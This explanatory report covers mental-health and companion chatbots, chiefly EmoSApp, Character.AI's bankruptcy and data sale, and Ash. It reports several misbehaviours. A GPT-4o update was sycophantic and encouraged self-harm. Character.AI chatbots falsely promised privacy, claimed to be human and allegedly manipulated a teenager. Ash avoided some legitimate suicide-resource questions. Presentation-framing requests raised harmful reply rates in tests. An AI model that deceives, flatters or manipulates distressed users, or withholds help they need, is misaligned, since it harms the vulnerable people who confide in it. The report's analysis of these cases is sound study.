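A deployer can keep most of the script's safety without ending the conversation. The app can show helplines while the person keeps talking, as in the Therabot trial. The chatbot should drop any fictional role and follow stricter instructions, with a guard model checking each reply. If the guard blocks a reply, the app can instead send a prepared sentence that asks whether the person is safe and who could be with them. This approach works only if the chatbot's model handles such conversations well. Nepal and colleagues point out that nobody has yet tested which way of continuing the conversation makes people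 more likely to seek help.

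## Companions that run on the user's own device

Some support chatbots run on the user's own phone or computer, so worrying conversations never reach staff who could review them. *An Offline Mobile Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (Vimaleswar A, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) describes EmoSApp (Emotional Support App), an Android app that works offline. Researchers at IISER Bhopal, a science institute in India, built it with students in mind.

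### Fitting a support model onto a phone

The team started from LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open-weight Meta model with 1.24 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as the models small developers often choose. Most of the new knowledge came from eight psychology textbooks. GPT-4o turned them, ten pages at a time, into 14,582 questions with answers, such as who developed cognitive therapy (Aaron Beck), and the team checked the results by hand. Such facts don't teach a model to comfort anyone, so the team added 1,300 conversations from ESConv, which Cheung and Yang also used, and 3,743 from ServeForEmo, in which GPT-4o wrote the messages of both the troubled person and the supporter.

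To fit the model on a phone, the team used quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. The original model uses 16 bits per weight, while EmoSApp uses four for most weights, which allows only 16 different values. The program handles these weights in groups of 32. In a simplified version, it divides the largest weight in a group by 7 to get a step size *s*, then stores each weight *w* as the whole number *q* = round(*w*/*s*). If the largest weight is 0.35, the step is 0.05. A weight of 0.12 is stored as 2, which the phone converts back to 2 × 0.05, or 0.10. Every reply depends on about a billion weights with small rounding errors like this one.

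When the team rounded the weights after fine-tuning, the model averaged 44.0% on nine tests of knowledge and common sense, below the 45.8% of Meta's original. Simulating the rounding during fine-tuning, so that the model could adjust to it, raised the average to 46.9%. The score on MMLU, the broad knowledge test that the Oxford team also used, still fell from 46.1% to 40.3%, even though the training material included many textbooks.

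Compression shrank the fine-tuned model from 2.30 to 1.03 gigabytes. On a phone with 8 gigabytes of memory, the wait for the first word fell from 46 seconds to under 6, and generation speed rose from 3.6 to 13.5 tokens a second. A reply of 60 tokens therefore takes about 10 seconds instead of more than a minute. The compressed model also ran on two phones with 6 gigabytes of memory, but not on one with 4.

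### Fifty students compare two models

Fifty students, with an average age of about 21, discussed the same problem with EmoSApp and with Meta's own compressed version of the model, which had no training for emotional support. The order was random, and each conversation lasted ten exchanges or ten minutes. The students then rated both from 1 to 5:

| Quality | Meta's model | EmoSApp |
|---|---|---|
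| Fluency | 3.94 | 4.26 |
| Identifying the problem | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Exploring the problem | 3.56 | 4.10 |
| Empathy | 3.76 | 4.18 |
| Suggestions | 4.14 | 4.02 |
| Overall | 3.58 | 3.84 |
| Safety (1 is completely safe, 5 is unsafe) | 1.10 | 1.20 |

The paper reports no significance tests. Assuming the two sets of ratings are independent, only the gains in exploration and empathy exceed the margin of error. The difference in safety could easily be due to chance, but the spread of the scores implies that each model received a 3 or worse from at least one student. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted to act as a mental health expert, rated the conversations of 21 students and scored EmoSApp higher on every quality, including the two on which the students had rated it slightly lower.

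In a published pair of conversations about stress over a thesis, Meta's model produced long lists of tips, while EmoSApp kept asking what was wrong. When the student said that they worked faster only once a deadline was set, EmoSApp misread this and sympathised with them for working faster than other people.

The students mostly brought everyday worries. About 28% of the conversations were about academic pressure, and only 8% were about low mood or depressive symptoms. No clinician rated the replies, and the team did not measure whether fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals. A and colleagues say the app is not for severe conditions and acknowledge that it gives only American helpline numbers, which are of little use to a student in Bhopal. Storing a short list of local numbers in the app, outside the model, would fix this without requiring an internet connection.

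### Companions assembled at home

Other people build a companion from separate programs, such as the popular SillyTavern. According to the blog post *SillyTavern vs Metahuman vs CharacterAI self hosted comparison* (2026), SillyTavern handles the characters, memory and chat window, while the model runs separately. The user can connect it to a model on the same computer, through a program such as Ollama, or to a company's model over the internet.

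The maker of Little Lantern, a simpler companion program, points out on the Substack newsletter llwyrnsloop that a companion people call "local" may still send every message to a company. The program runs on the user's computer, but the model usually belongs to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

Enthusiasts' reasons for running everything themselves are easy to find. *SillyTavern is the self hosted AI chat I use every day* (2026) lists full control, no monthly bills and no corporate surveillance. There is less research on these users. For *A Life of Its Own* (2026), Feng, Xiao and Shen interviewed ten women aged 19 to 37 who had built or modified their own companions. Nine described the companion as a romantic partner, and six had never programmed before. The women used general-purpose models, some through the companies' ordinary apps, so the study covers people who build companions,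 not specifically those who keep them offline.

Feng and colleagues also read the code of twelve open-source projects. Many of these programs can run the model on a timer and let it message a user who has not written. The builder can enforce a limit on these messages in code, for example by blocking them after midnight. If the builder only writes "don't message me at night" in the prompt, the model may ignore it. The interviewees typically added enforced limits only after something had gone wrong.

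### What the user gains

People tell romantic companions about their fantasies, grief, trauma and daily routines, according to *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (2026). A company that stores these conversations can read them, hand them to a court, try to sell them if it goes out of business, or train models on them. FlowingData's *Running an LLM on your laptop* (2025) quotes Giada Pistilli, an ethicist at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, who warns that a model may repeat users' personal stories to strangers.

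Running the model entirely on the user's device removes the company from all of this, but it does not protect the user from people nearby. EmoSApp keeps its conversation logs on the phone, where a partner or parent who knows the passcode might find them. For a teenager hiding something from their family, that may be a bigger worry than a distant company.

Users also gain a companion that no company can alter or retire. OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, a closed model, suggests how much this can matter to them. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it within days after protests, and retired it in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, often as grief for a friend, while 13% described relying on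 it for work. One user insisted that a companion called Rui could not exist on another model.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) followed the protest until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship. Only 976 posts asked for long-term preservation, such as open weights or a copy to run at home. An AI model sorted the posts, and Wu has not finished checking its reliability, so these figures are approximate.

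The posts are convincing evidence that losing a companion can hurt badly, even though people who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users and may exaggerate for an audience. The evidence is stronger because users of dedicated companion apps reacted in much the same way. Lai cites earlier studies in which people mourned when Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023 and when another app, Soulmate, shut down. It is not known how many GPT-4o users felt this way, or for how long.

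Some people preferred the replacement model. Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, surveyed 43 people with AI companions, one of whom was pleased that theirs was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that attachment strong enough to make users fight a model's retirement is a safety concern. Users' grief can be real even if the company was right to retire the model.

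Many of the people Lee and colleagues studied tried to move their companions to another service by transferring instructions and written memories. Someone who has the model's weights does not need to do this as long as they keep a backup. However, users can only back up models with open weights, so nobody could have saved Rui this way.

### When nobody else sees the conversation

A company that can change a model after release can also repair it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, learned that the new version was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm, and restored the previous one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than three million downloads a month. If that model had the same fault, OpenAI could not recall the copies people had downloaded.

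With an offline app, the fault might not be discovered. If it affected one conversation in 10,000, the 50 conversations students had with EmoSApp would have had a 0.5% chance of including it. A hosted service with 20,000 conversations a day would produce about two examples daily, which staff could find if they looked. The maker of an offline app hears only from users who write in, and someone in a crisis is unlikely to report the fault. The maker also can't tell a regulator how many people use the app or how many were harmed.

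The loss matters most in an emergency. In the Therabot trial, staff could step in when a participant seemed to be in danger. An EmoSApp user in the same situation would get only the model's advice to talk to someone they trust, and perhaps a helpline number.

### A small classifier on the phone

An offline app can still include a guard model. In *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification*, Pinzuti, Tüscher and Ferreira Castro (2025) tested whether a guard model small enough for a phone could recognise emotional danger. They took nearly 16,000 posts from mental health datasets and had GPT-3.5 write a safe and an unsafe text from each. They used LoRA to fine-tune LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, the same model as in EmoSApp, to separate safe from unsafe texts and name the type of danger. They compared it with a 70-billion-parameter Llama that was given a few examples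 in its prompt.

These are the shares of unsafe texts that each model classified correctly, for the three types of danger with the most data:

| Type of danger | Fine-tuned 1B model | 70B model with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and other controlled substances | 78% | 71% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 81% | 96% |
| Violence and hate | 99% | 86% |
| Average | 86% | 84% |

The small model needed less than 2 gigabytes of graphics memory, under a twentieth of what the large one used, so an app could check messages for danger without sending them off the device. EmoSApp and the classifier share a base model, and both teams trained only LoRA weights, which are small sets of weights added to that model. Neither team tried it, but one compressed copy of the base model on the phone could in principle switch between the two sets, using one for talking and the other for checking.

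Of every 100 texts about suicide or self-harm, which are the most important for a support app to catch, the classifier marked 19 as safe or put them in the wrong category. Comparing the two models' averages is also unfair, because only the small model had trained on thousands of similar texts.

Accuracy on unsafe texts can also mislead. Before fine-tuning, with a few examples in its prompt, the 1B model scored 100% on suicide and 0% on the other two types, which suggests it labelled every unsafe text as suicide. Scores on unsafe texts also do not measure how often the fine-tuned model would flag an ordinary message by mistake.

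Another problem is that people in distress rarely write like the texts used here. The published instructions asked GPT-3.5 to describe scenes that an image generator could draw, and the unsafe scenes had to show the danger concretely. Pinzuti and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have learned GPT-3.5's style as well as the signs of risk. They also measured memory on a data-centre processor, so the speed on a phone is unknown.

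If the classifier detects danger, the app can carry out the parts of a crisis protocol that need no staff. It can open the phone's dialler or a text message to a friend without an internet connection. It can bring in a trained person only if the user agrees to contact one.

### Private choice and the duty to protect

An adult might tell an offline companion that she is thinking of ending her life. Someone who puts privacy first would compare the app to a diary. An adult may write whatever she likes in a diary, and nobody expects the company that sold it to read it. Another argument is practical, since people who expect the police or their parents to find out may never mention suicide, and the app then has no chance to suggest help. Jacobson had Therabot continue the conversation during a crisis for a similar reason.

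Unlike a diary, a companion app replies to its user. Its maker chose the model that writes the replies and could foresee that some users would be in danger. When a user is in crisis, her wish for privacy may be one she would still hold next week, or it may be part of the crisis. Therapists also promise confidentiality, but they can break it when a client's life is at risk, and many people are later glad that someone stepped in.

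Both sides can accept a guard model and helpline information that stay on the user's phone. They disagree about whether the app should ever contact someone else without the user's consent at that moment. The detectors' weakness is a strong argument against allowing this. When crises are rare, most alarms are false, so automatic messages would expose many people who were in no danger, some of them to a relative they had good reason to avoid.

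It would be better for the app to ask in advance. During setup, a user could name a friend and decide whether the app may message that person in an emergency. This respects the user's judgement while they are well. It does little for someone who has nobody to name or who skips the question, and it suits children poorly, since an offline app cannot reliably check their age.

The maker's duty also depends on whether the user chose to go without protections. A hobbyist who builds a companion in SillyTavern and removes the guard model has made that choice, but a student who installs a finished app has not, so the app's protections should be on from the start. The maker also has a duty to test more before release than a hosted service does, because it will not see later failures.

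### What each party can still do after release

Meta, as the original developer, can publish a corrected model, warn about the old one and stop distributing it. This makes the faulty version harder to find, but existing copies keep working. An original developer has more options before release, when it can remove dangerous material from the training data, test how the model behaves after fine-tuning, and stage the release by giving a small group access first. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. Six mentioned selecting data for safety, only gpt-oss reported tests of harmful fine-tuning, and none described a staged release.

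Even thorough preparation would not make a model safe for a support app. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering the training data can keep a model from learning about a whole scientific field, but works poorly for general tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. In outside tests, training meant to resist tampering has so far withstood only a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning.

A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take down a faulty model and put a warning on its page. Finding the versions that other people have made from it is harder. Researchers can compare two sets of weights to see whether one probably descends from the other. A single comparison takes little computation, but charting a whole site would take millions of comparisons. Watermarks hidden in a model's output can disappear after fine-tuning or quantisation, and EmoSApp's makers used both. A hosting site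 also has no control over a file that someone has already copied to a phone.

The app maker is closest to the user and can do the most. It can release a new version with better weights, a stronger guard model or corrected phone numbers. The app could also check for safety notices whenever the phone is online. Such a check would reveal to the server that someone has the app, but nothing they had told it.

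Users can refuse these updates, and some will, because an update may change the companion they wanted to keep. They can also switch off any protection that sits outside the model. In EmoSApp, they can rewrite the system prompt, because the software the app runs on cannot lock it. The maker can at least let users update the guard model and the helpline list separately from the companion model, so that they can accept a repair without losing a familiar companion.

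## Character.AI from open models to bankruptcy

Offline companions keep conversations on the user's phone, but Character.AI, the companion platform most popular with American teenagers, kept its users' conversations and trained its models on them. When the company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, those conversations became some of the assets it could sell.

### From its own models to other companies'

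Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, two former Google researchers, founded Character.AI in 2021 and trained their own models from scratch. Their investor Andreessen Horowitz explained the appeal on its website, a16z, by saying that users' conversations fed back into the underlying model, so the characters improved the more people talked to them. Users also told the team that characters had supported them when they felt down. Karandeep Anand, who became chief executive in 2025, nevertheless called the product a role-play app, not a companion app, according to Futurism.

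In 2024 Google rehired both Character.AI founders and licensed the company's technology in a deal worth $2.7 billion. In *Interview with Character.AI CEO Karan Anand*, Anand told themediabrain that the licence was "purely a backward-looking tech licensing deal" to help Google build its Gemini models. In August 2024 Character.AI announced, in a statement quoted by Willison, that it would make "greater use of third-party LLMs alongside our own". Many more pretrained models had become available, so the company could put more effort into adapting them.

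In July 2025, Character.AI released software for fine-tuning mixture-of-experts models, which are very large models that use only some of their weights for each token (Zhang, 2025, *Character.AI Unveils pipeling-sft*). Anand told Wired that the company relied more than ever on open models such as Meta's Llama and DeepSeek.

Character.AI told the Australian regulator eSafety that, as of 30 September 2025, about 33% of the models behind its service were its own, 52% were commercial models that someone else had already fine-tuned, and 15% were versions fine-tuned by volunteers on sites like Hugging Face. These categories don't distinguish open from closed weights. The percentages include image and audio models and don't reflect how many replies each model wrote.

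*Character.AI Enhances Engagement with New Open-Source Models* (Pinkston, 2025) summarises an August 2025 blog post in which Character.AI described its method and results. The company used supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, the same stages as Meta. It also simulated the rounding of compressed weights during training, as EmoSApp's makers did. In tests with users, the new models raised time on the platform by 22% and the number of sessions by 13%, so the average session became about 8% longer (1.22/1.13). Retention of light users rose by 14%. The company then released one of the models, PipSqueak, to millions of people.

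Users also rated 60% more messages as positive. Some of that increase could reflect longer use, since people who receive more messages have more to rate. None of the results measures users' well-being.

### Which harms came before the switch

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024, six months before Character.AI announced its greater use of outside models. The company was then building the product on its own, so his death is not evidence about Llama, DeepSeek or open models in general. Neither is most of what the first families to sue alleged, because several lawsuits were already under way by December 2024.

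Later incidents are harder to trace to a particular model. In November 2026, the law scholar Andelka Phillips asked two Character.AI characters whether they were human, and reported in *The Ticker Tape* that both claimed to be. One was playing Oscar Wilde, so a user might take its answer as part of the fiction. But a user misled by such an answer could not tell whether the company's own model or a fine-tuned open one had written it. Only the company could tell a court, and only if it had recorded the model's name and version with each reply.

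When Character.AI switched from its own models to Llama, it went from being both original developer and deployer to being only the deployer. It may not have known everything about Llama's training data. eSafety considers that such a deployer can still fine-tune the model further and remains responsible for filtering messages and replies. A family would have the same complaint about a missing crisis protocol whichever model the company had used.

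### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October 2024. Her complaint alleged that its chatbot was emotionally manipulative and made to seem human, drew her son into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, according to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. She argued that the company had released a negligent and reckless product, but no jury heard her claims.

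The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protected the chatbot's replies as free speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the replies were speech. She also allowed claims that the app was a defective product, as long as they concerned its design and not the ideas its characters expressed.

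When a company asks for dismissal, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and considers only whether they would support a legal claim. The judge therefore did not decide whether the app was defective, whether it contributed to Setzer's death, or whether the First Amendment might protect the replies after all.

The line between design and expression would be hard to apply to a fine-tuned model. A missing age check is clearly part of the design. A character's declaration of love looks like expression, but the model may produce it only because the company trained it on replies that kept people talking. A trial might have forced the court to decide whether such training counts as design or expression.

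According to Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, Character.AI settled several lawsuits early in 2026 that accused it of pushing teenagers to self-harm and suicide. Jones writes that by October the parties in Garcia's case had settled and the court had dismissed it. A settlement can bring a family money sooner and spare them from hearing lawyers argue over their child's last months. But these cases ended without a trial or any finding about fault or cause, so they did not establish that a chatbot company is liable for a user's death. The next family will also have to gather its own evidence on how the company tested its models.

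Other private suits and investigations by US states and foreign regulators were still open in December, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Some states have brought claims that don't require proof that a chatbot caused a death. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that the company collected data from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent, used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed this. Pennsylvania alleges that the company's chatbots practised medicine unlawfully.

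### The end of open-ended chat for under-18s

For most of this period Character.AI accepted users from age 13. It told eSafety that in mid-2025 it ran a separate version for users under 18, with stricter filters, fewer characters, reports for parents and a notice after an hour's use. In this version, either a user's message or the chatbot's reply could trigger a referral to help, while for adults only words on a set list triggered one. Such a list would miss the private code name that the Ash user had given self-harm.

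The company had 37 people working on safety, including 16 moderators. In October 2026 the app had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it, according to a US Justice Department filing described by Smalley (2026) in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. If the number of moderators had stayed the same, each would have been responsible for 750,000 users. Moderators could review what the classifiers flagged or users reported, but they could not follow conversations as Therabot's staff did.

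Late in 2025, Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with characters. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company called the steps "extraordinary" and in many respects more conservative than its competitors'. In 2026 it announced further measures, including support resources for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, closer monitoring of conversations and a way to block other users.

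No court had ordered the ban, which removed the kind of conversation at the centre of Garcia's case. But the ban depended on knowing users' ages, and as of September 2025 the company had no robust way to check them. It relied on app-store ratings and the ages users entered at sign-up. A 14-year-old who had claimed to be 20 would keep the open-ended chats and would never have had the teenage version's protections. Australian users got age checks in early 2026.

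A sudden ban also hurts teenagers who had come to rely on a character. Adults grieved when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, and there is little reason to think a lonely 15-year-old would be less upset. This is a stronger reason to give teenagers notice and offer them another source of support than to leave the chats open.

### The sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises the sale or reorganisation of its business. It estimated its assets and liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each, according to AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process, Proposes to Sell Some Assets to Disney* (2026). Disney made the opening bid for part of the business, offering $20 million for a licence to the company's technology.

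Two days after the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia intervened to protect users' data. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they asked, among other things, that any buyer honour users' choices to opt out. The 48-page contract the company then offered bidders contained none of the states' nine conditions, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026).

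On 14 November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder for the app and its user data. The LLC had existed for one day and offered $10 million. By 20 November the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general, and it objected to this sale too. The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million that users had registered as belonging to minors. The data included chats with "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. They also included profiles, IP addresses and the risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to flagged users, according to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*.

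The risk scores on that list are troubling. Staff need such records to follow up after a crisis, but if Character.AI's scores reflect signs of self-harm, the safety system has also produced a list of vulnerable people. An insurer or advertiser could use the scores far more easily than millions of pages of chat.

The states did win some oversight when the court ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who reviews how a sale would affect customers' data. Nguyen (2026) announced the appointment on behalf of Oregon's attorney general in *Keeping Kids Safe* on 18 November. On 24 November, Judge Brendan Shannon approved Smirks and Pangs as opening bidder, on condition that the company name the bidder's backer. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The ombudsman and the Justice Department's bankruptcy office then withdrew their objections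 to the bidder's role, but the states did not.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid worth more than $32 million, of which $24.7 million was cash. Disney won its licence for $20 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said users' information would move with the platform so that they could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The buyer would not receive under-18s' accounts or associated data.

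Excluding minors appears to be a real concession, because the states had counted their accounts in the November deal. How much it protects children depends on how the company decides who is a minor. If it goes by registered age, the account of every child who claimed to be an adult will be transferred with the adult accounts.

As of 5 December 2026, Judge Shannon had not approved either sale. He was due to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete both around the end of the month.

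### Who compensates the injured?

The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). If the court agrees, the buyer gets the app without the company's past liabilities. Someone whom the app injured in 2025 would generally have to claim against the old company, whose assets by then would be mostly the money from the sale. The bankruptcy filing also automatically pauses most private lawsuits against the company.

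That money goes first to lenders with security over the company's property and to the costs of the case, including lawyers. People with injury claims normally come later, alongside unpaid suppliers and others without security. If the sale brings in *S*, the earlier claims take *P*, and the remaining claims add up to *U*, each of the remaining claimants receives a share

*r* = (*S* − *P*) / *U*.

The two winning bids include about $45 million in cash, assuming Disney pays entirely in cash. If *P* were $15 million and *U* were $60 million (both invented figures), *r* would be 0.5, and a family with a $2 million claim would receive $1 million. The company put its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million, so the real share could be considerably higher or lower. An unpaid settlement would usually join the other claims awaiting payment.

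Injured people can look for someone else to pay, such as an insurer, which may cover part of a claim. Garcia had also sued Google, which was solvent and closely tied to the company's founders and early technology. In 2024 Google had paid about 50 times as much as the two winning bidders offered for the business two years later. A family whose child talked to a fine-tuned Llama would have a weaker connection to Meta to rely on, because Meta may never have known about the character. The more a deployer builds on free models, the more likely it is to be the only company an injured user can realistically sue, and it may own very little.

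Compulsory insurance would deal with this more reliably than a lawsuit after the money has gone. Insurers would also have a reason to ask for test results before covering an app, which few customers can do. Premiums could drive out small, careful developers along with careless ones, but scaling the required cover to the number of users would reduce that problem. A company with 12 million users a month would then need more cover than a small developer.

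### What users agreed to when they confided

The states pointed out that Character.AI's privacy policy read, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" and thought parts of it might allow the company to sell at least some chats. The chatbots promised privacy much more clearly. When users asked whether conversations were private, one replied that nothing would be shared "without your explicit permission", according to the filing that Smalley describes. A therapist character made a similar promise to testers from two consumer groups.

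These replies were false, and no lawyer had approved them. They came from a model trained to sound like someone worth confiding in, and a person in distress is more likely to ask the character than to read the policy. It seems fair to hold the deployer to its chatbot's statements. Otherwise a company gains from the trust its chatbot creates and can then rely on small print that few users have read.

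Supporters of the sale can reply that businesses with sensitive records are often sold. When a doctor sells a practice, the patients' files usually go with it, and patients would be worse off if the new doctor knew nothing about them. Character.AI's users likewise keep their characters and histories, which many of them will want. The buyer has said it is committed to the company's safety and privacy standards.

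The comparison with a doctor's files works only if the duty of confidence moves with them, since a new doctor has the same obligations as the old one. The states complained that the November contract did not require the buyer to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the company's privacy promises ended when the deal closed, and that the contract depended on a court order allowing the chats to move without further consent. A public commitment is weaker than a term that users or regulators can enforce. Rijo (2026), in *What the therapist bot heard*, reports that the Consumer Federation of America warned the judge that chats with therapist characters could end up with advertising firms and data brokers.

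Someone who tells a character about an eating disorder has agreed to let a company process the message and reply, but not necessarily to let any future owner use it for any purpose. If intimate chats were kept out of a sale unless each user opted in, many people would never answer the email and would lose their histories. A workable compromise would transfer ordinary accounts under the old promises, with a right to delete that binds every later owner, and require separate consent for chats about health. Children's chats should be excluded from the sale, because a 13-year-old can't meaningfully consent to a sale that nobody had mentioned.

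Any such limit may leave less money for the families with claims, because bidders offer less for an app without its users' histories. The court therefore has to weigh compensation for some users against the privacy of millions of others, including vulnerable people who confided in the chatbot.

Deleting the chats would still leave the models trained on them. Character.AI fine-tuned its models on individual and collective chat histories, so they might repeat personal details from those chats. The states asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data from the sale, along with models trained on it. They cited orders by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that made WW International and the photo app Everalbum destroy models built on improperly obtained information. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models.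 Someone could check this, because the company told its proposed buyer that it had records, for each model, of where the transferred training data came from and which consents applied.

A company that had trained its models from scratch could lose years of work if it had to destroy them. A company that fine-tunes open models would lose much less, because it could download the base model again and repeat the fine-tuning without the disputed chats, although the characters its users knew might be slightly different afterward.

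## Ash and the rules on AI therapy

Slingshot AI, a New York start-up, launched Ash in July 2025 as a free phone app built specifically for mental health support, whereas Character.AI called its product a role-play app. Ash's purpose exposed it to laws on therapy and medical devices. By the end of January 2026, Slingshot had blocked users in Illinois and withdrawn from the UK.

### How Slingshot trained Ash

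Slingshot AI described three phases of training in its launch announcement. It first trained the model on behavioural-health data covering many styles of therapy. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts this collection at more than 900,000 hours of anonymised transcripts, which Slingshot obtained with the permission of the people in care. Clinicians then fine-tuned the model for conversations with an AI instead of a therapist.

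The last phase was reinforcement learning. *Training Ash, Slingshot AI’s foundation LLM for psychology*, by Nebius, the cloud company that supplied the processors, explains how Slingshot calculates the reward. It combines a reward model trained on clinicians' comparisons, which carries the most weight, with signals from users and grades from a general language model. The user signals include ratings and whether people return to the app, so engagement still has some effect on the reward. As with Chai's labels, return visits don't show whether a person is getting better or becoming dependent.

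### Which model did it start from?

Slingshot says in its announcement that it "built Ash from the ground up", but Hull and colleagues write that the company started with a general-purpose pretrained language model. Neither they nor Stamatis and colleagues name the model. Nebius cites Slingshot's infrastructure lead, Alexey Bukhtiyarov, on training a "Qwen3-235B backbone", an open-weight model from Alibaba with 235 billion weights. According to Nebius, Ash switches between models of 32 to 235 billion weights during a conversation.

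At least one version of Ash therefore appears to be built on an open model. Nebius gives no date for the change, so it is unclear which model participants in Slingshot's studies used.

Anyone judging Ash's safety needs to know which base models it uses, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections as well as strengthen them. Liao and colleagues tested ten models as companions, and Qwen3-32B had the highest unsafe rate. Nebius doesn't say whether Ash's smallest model is Qwen3-32B. If it is, an evaluator would want to know how much of that weakness remained after Slingshot's training. Slingshot has compared Ash with other companies' models but has not published a comparison with Ash's own base models. If researchers later find a fault in a base model, outsiders also won't know whether to look for it in Ash.

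### Improvement without a comparison group

Hull and colleagues work at Slingshot, New York University and the University of Washington. They followed 299 American adults, recruited through ads on Meta's platforms, who had at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety. After ten weeks, average depression scores on the PHQ-9 had fallen from 15.5 to 10.2, and anxiety scores on a similar questionnaire had fallen from 13.1 to 9.4. Loneliness also fell. The study, first released in November 2025 and since extended, found that the improvements lasted 12 months.

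Everyone in the study used Ash, so the researchers could compare participants only with their own earlier scores. People had to score at least 10 on one of the questionnaires to join, and some would have improved without Ash, as people on the Therabot trial's waiting list did without Therabot. Some of Ash's participants were also getting other treatment, with 37% taking psychiatric medication and 24% in therapy. The study left out anyone who never completed a follow-up questionnaire, which would exclude many people who tried Ash once and disliked it.

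Hull and colleagues acknowledge that natural recovery or a placebo effect could explain the results. They point out that control groups in other studies improved by only about 16%, compared with roughly a third in this one, but those groups contained different people.

Nebius reports that 76% of users had fewer symptoms of depression after ten weeks. But in their own analysis, Hull and colleagues placed 57% of participants in a "non-responding" group. Both figures can be right if a one-point drop in a depression score counts as fewer symptoms.

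Slingshot and US government grants helped pay for the study. All five researchers had financial ties to the company. Three were current or former employees, one held shares, and one had a research grant from it. *Therapy chatbot study lands with a thud* (Aguilar, 2025) reports that outside experts considered the work an important step but saw many limitations.

A larger company study is also weakened by the lack of a control group. In *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026) followed 1,284 new users for four weeks. Average life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 out of 10, and people left home on slightly more days a week. Users were no more likely than before to believe they had special abilities, which is some reassurance that Ash was not inflating their self-image. Half of the users spent at least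 39 hours in the app, or about 84 minutes a day. Emotional dependence is an obvious risk at that level of use, but the researchers did not measure it.

### Tests on prompts and on real conversations

Stamatis and colleagues compared Ash with six general models, including three versions of GPT-5 and two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. The prompts, about self-harm, eating disorders and drug use, came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Ash gave harmful replies 6.2% of the time, compared with 17% to 52% for the others. When the user added that the request was for a presentation, Ash's rate doubled to 12.3%, while the others ranged from 31% to 76%. Every model did almost perfectly on two further tests.

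The researchers ran all seven models without system prompts or guard models, so the results don't show how the finished apps would compare. Ash also avoided some questions that deserved an answer. When asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, it answered directly 25% of the time, compared with 74% to 100% for the general models. But when a user disclosed such thoughts and asked for advice, Ash answered directly 93% of the time, more often than any other model. Stamatis and colleagues accept that Ash's low rate of direct answers could reflect either good judgement or indiscriminate avoidance.

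The audit of real use covered 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share data for research. A language model checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Psychologists then read conversations that the model had flagged but Ash's own classifier had missed. Ash had given crisis resources in all but three of the cases the psychologists confirmed.

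Those three involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of the session. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact a person but gave no helpline number. In the third, Ash calmed the user without mentioning any resources.

The audit examined only Ash, so it can't show whether ChatGPT would have done worse with the same users. It also can't show whether anyone used the helpline. Slingshot and the US National Institute of Mental Health funded the research, and four of the six researchers worked for Slingshot.

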